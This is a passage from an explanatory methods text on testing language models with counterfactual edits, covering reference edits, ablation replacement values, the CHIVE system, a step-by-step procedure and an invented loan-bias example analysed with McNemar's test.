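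Averaging signed changes can reveal a consistent shift that barely affects the average squared change. Suppose a gender swap always lowers a score by 0.5, while incidental effects of wording move it up or down at random with a standard deviation of 5. The average squared change is 25 for a paraphrase and 25.25 for the swap, a difference of 1 per cent. But over 4,472 texts, the random changes almost cancel out, and the average signed change has a standard error of about 0.07, so the shift of −0.5 is easy to detect.

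Yang and colleagues also tested DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people that vary by age, race and gender. None of the 14 demographic changes differed significantly from a paraphrase, but the significance tests compared only the sizes of the changes, not their directions. This weakens the negative result. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the paraphrases moved scores up and down about equally, a shift of this size could still be a consistent racial preference.

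### Other possible references

A paraphrase is only one possible reference, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a medical description can change its meaning. If "sharp pain" becomes "strong pain", a different diagnosis may be correct. Paraphrases then change answers for good reasons, which sets the rate of change that the target edit must exceed too high. A non-significant result therefore means only that the test could not distinguish the edit from rewording, and the model may still use the feature. Nor does such a result make the changed answers acceptable, since a model that changes 14 per cent of its answers after a harmless paraphrase is unreliable for patients of any gender.

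Yang and colleagues repeated the MedPerturb tests with a simpler reference that added one irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. The gender edits still had no significant effect, but both kinds of style edit now did, even in the larger model. The style edits rewrite much more text than one added sentence, so their size probably explains much of the difference.

The weakest reference is the same prompt sent again, which measures the noise floor, or how often the output changes when the prompt does not. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each version of each prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. Only 2 of these 14 also had a significant effect compared with paraphrases. The two tests used different measures, which may explain part of the drop.

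Rewriting a text twice offers another reference. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied the scores that reward models give. When they asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, it often corrected spelling mistakes as well. They therefore had it change the attribute back, and compared the two rewrites:

effect = score(text rewritten twice) − score(text rewritten once).

Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the corrections cancel out when the two are compared. To check this, Reber and colleagues added spelling mistakes only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change the first letter to a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although the first letter should hardly matter. A second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, and its score stayed at −5.6. Across the whole set, comparing the originals with a single rewrite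 gave a false effect that grew with the number of mistakes, while comparing the two rewrites gave an effect close to zero.

The method assumes that the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effects add to the effect of the attribute without interacting with it. If a model responded to gender only in badly spelled texts, the double rewrite would miss this effect, because both texts it compares have had their spelling corrected.

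### Removing information and contradicting it

A reference edit can't correct for the wrong choice of contrast. Suppose a model adds 1 to a review's score for the word "good", subtracts 1 for "bad" and ignores neutral words. Replacing "good" with a neutral word lowers the score by 1, but replacing it with "bad" lowers it by 2. The first edit only removes evidence, while the second also gives evidence for the opposite conclusion. Likewise, in the robot tests, a blank removed the request and a changed instruction replaced it with a different one.

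Replacing a value can damage a model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts information that makes the model treat the input as a different one or respond in a way it never did in training. Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage as the replacement. Zeros, means and randomly drawn values remove no more information about the input than this constant does, so any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing.

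One study measured how much different replacement values damaged GPT-2's predictions of which of two people in a sentence received something. For the median component, the least damaging constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero, 33 per cent as much as the mean and 18 per cent as much as a value from another input. By this argument, about nine-tenths of the damage from zeros did not come from missing information.

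In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues investigated whether language models use different neurons for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning. They compared zero and mean replacements with counterfactual ones, which gave selected neurons the activations they would have had on an alternative version of the problem. Each alternative had the same number of tokens but a different answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15.

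They chose the 0.1 per cent of neurons that seemed most important for one task, replaced their activations, and tested the model on other tasks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Qwen2.5-32B lost on other tasks of the same kind, with the loss on tasks of different kinds in brackets.

| Kind of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
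| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

The results from all three replacements support the main conclusion, that the neurons matter more for tasks of the same kind, but the sizes of the effects differ greatly. For physical reasoning, counterfactual values reduced accuracy eight times as much as means did. Han and colleagues expected this because counterfactual values push the model towards the wrong answer. Their selection method may also have contributed, since it ranked neurons by the estimated effect of this same replacement. A researcher who wants to know how much accuracy depends on these neurons should therefore not treat 14.9 points as the accuracy lost by removing them.

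### Testing an explanation with many edits

A single edit can show that an output changed, but several edits may point to different explanations for the change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated a series of such tests at Anthropic with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts. A language model then picks out unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a single response shows it. The question stays the same throughout the investigation, so the definition of the behavior can't be changed to fit the results.

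An AI agent then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times for the evaluation data, with 30 new responses each time. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

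This edit alone doesn't show whether the meaning of the old names caused the error or whether any new names would have prevented it. Other edits helped separate these explanations. The names "upper" and "lower" still triggered the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. So changing the names was not enough, and names that suggest a range seem to have caused the error. "Upper" and "lower" served as a reference edit because they changed the wording but kept the suspected cause.

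Karvonen and colleagues also had a language model describe each edit without knowing its effect and flag those that changed several things at once. Another agent repeated the edits to test treatment variation irrelevance, since the same description can lead to different wordings. About 90 per cent of the edits passed each check. Karvonen and colleagues still don't treat the explanations as established truth, because many probably omit details or are partly wrong, and they warn that isolating a suspected cause is often difficult.

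An edit counted as effective if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 13 points. A measured change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true change could be 30 points when the measured change is 15. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later used the same system with 10 responses per prompt, which raises the maximum standard error to 22 points.

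### A procedure

The following steps combine these controls.

1. **State the contrast.** "Does gender matter?" is too vague. "Does the model reject more loan applications from women than otherwise identical ones from men?" specifies both values, the output and the direction. The tester should decide this before seeing any results.
2. **Choose a valid alternative value.** It should be possible, and it should fit the rest of the input. In one loan application, the program that Arcuschin and colleagues used gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia, which is possible but unusual. Distances from real data can help find such cases.
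3. **Hold format and length fixed.** *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) used templates for this. Its prompts differed only in race, gender and the grammar that depends on them.
4. **Add a reference edit and repeat the identical input.** The reference should change about as much of the input as the target edit does. The repeats show the noise floor, which was very high for one model in the driving-control study.
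5. **Classify the responses before comparing decisions.** Refusals and empty replies need their own count in every condition.
6. **Include a case where an effect is known to exist.** If the test misses that effect, a negative result elsewhere means little. This case should ideally be about as small as the effect the tester hopes to find.
7. **Repeat the test with a second substitute and report any disagreement.** For gender, the tester could use different names or remove the gender words instead of swapping them. Different results may mean that the wording matters, or that the two substitutes answer different questions.

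The table lists suitable substitutes for each aim and kind of input.

| Aim | Table column | Text | Image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: what would the model do without this information? | Values sampled from other records, or a missing-value marker from training | A neutral phrase, or a marker the model learned in training | Several generated fills, or other real images if the whole image is under test |
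| Comparison: why this output and not the output for a specific alternative? | The alternative value, such as last year's price | The same sentence with one attribute changed | The same scene with one object changed, such as a green light for a red one |
| Realistic change: what would happen if the world changed? | New values for all the linked columns | A new text with every detail that would change | A new recording or simulation of the changed scene |

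### An invented example with 200 prompts

Suppose a bank tests a language model on 200 loan applications, each from a man (all numbers here are invented). The target edit changes the applicant to a woman, and the reference edit is a paraphrase of the same size. The bank also sends every original application a second time. All the responses are usable. The target edit flips 30 decisions, the paraphrase flips 24 and the repeat flips 18.

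The target edit flips 6 percentage points more decisions than the repeat, but the paraphrase also flips 3 points more than the repeat. To compare the two edits, the bank needs to know which applications flipped under each.

| | Paraphrase flips the decision | Paraphrase does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target edit flips the decision | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Target edit does not | 14 | 156 | 170 |
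| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the applications on which the edits disagree. The ten that flipped under both don't help to distinguish the edits. Some of them may have flipped because the original decision was itself an unusual one. The statistic is

(20 − 14)² / (20 + 14) = 36/34 ≈ 1.06.

The statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The excess of 3 percentage points is therefore not evidence of a specific effect of gender. But an effect can't be ruled out, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 9 points. If the proportions stayed the same, the bank would need about 730 applications for the statistic to reach 3.84.

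The bank asked about rejections, so it should also look at the direction of the flips. Suppose that 25 of the 30 flips under the target edit turned an approval into a rejection and 5 did the reverse, while the paraphrase produced 12 of each. McNemar's statistic for approvals before and after the target edit is (25 − 5)²/30, or about 13.3, and for the paraphrase it is 0. The edit would have caused a net loss of 20 approvals among 200 applicants, although it flipped only six more decisions than the paraphrase.
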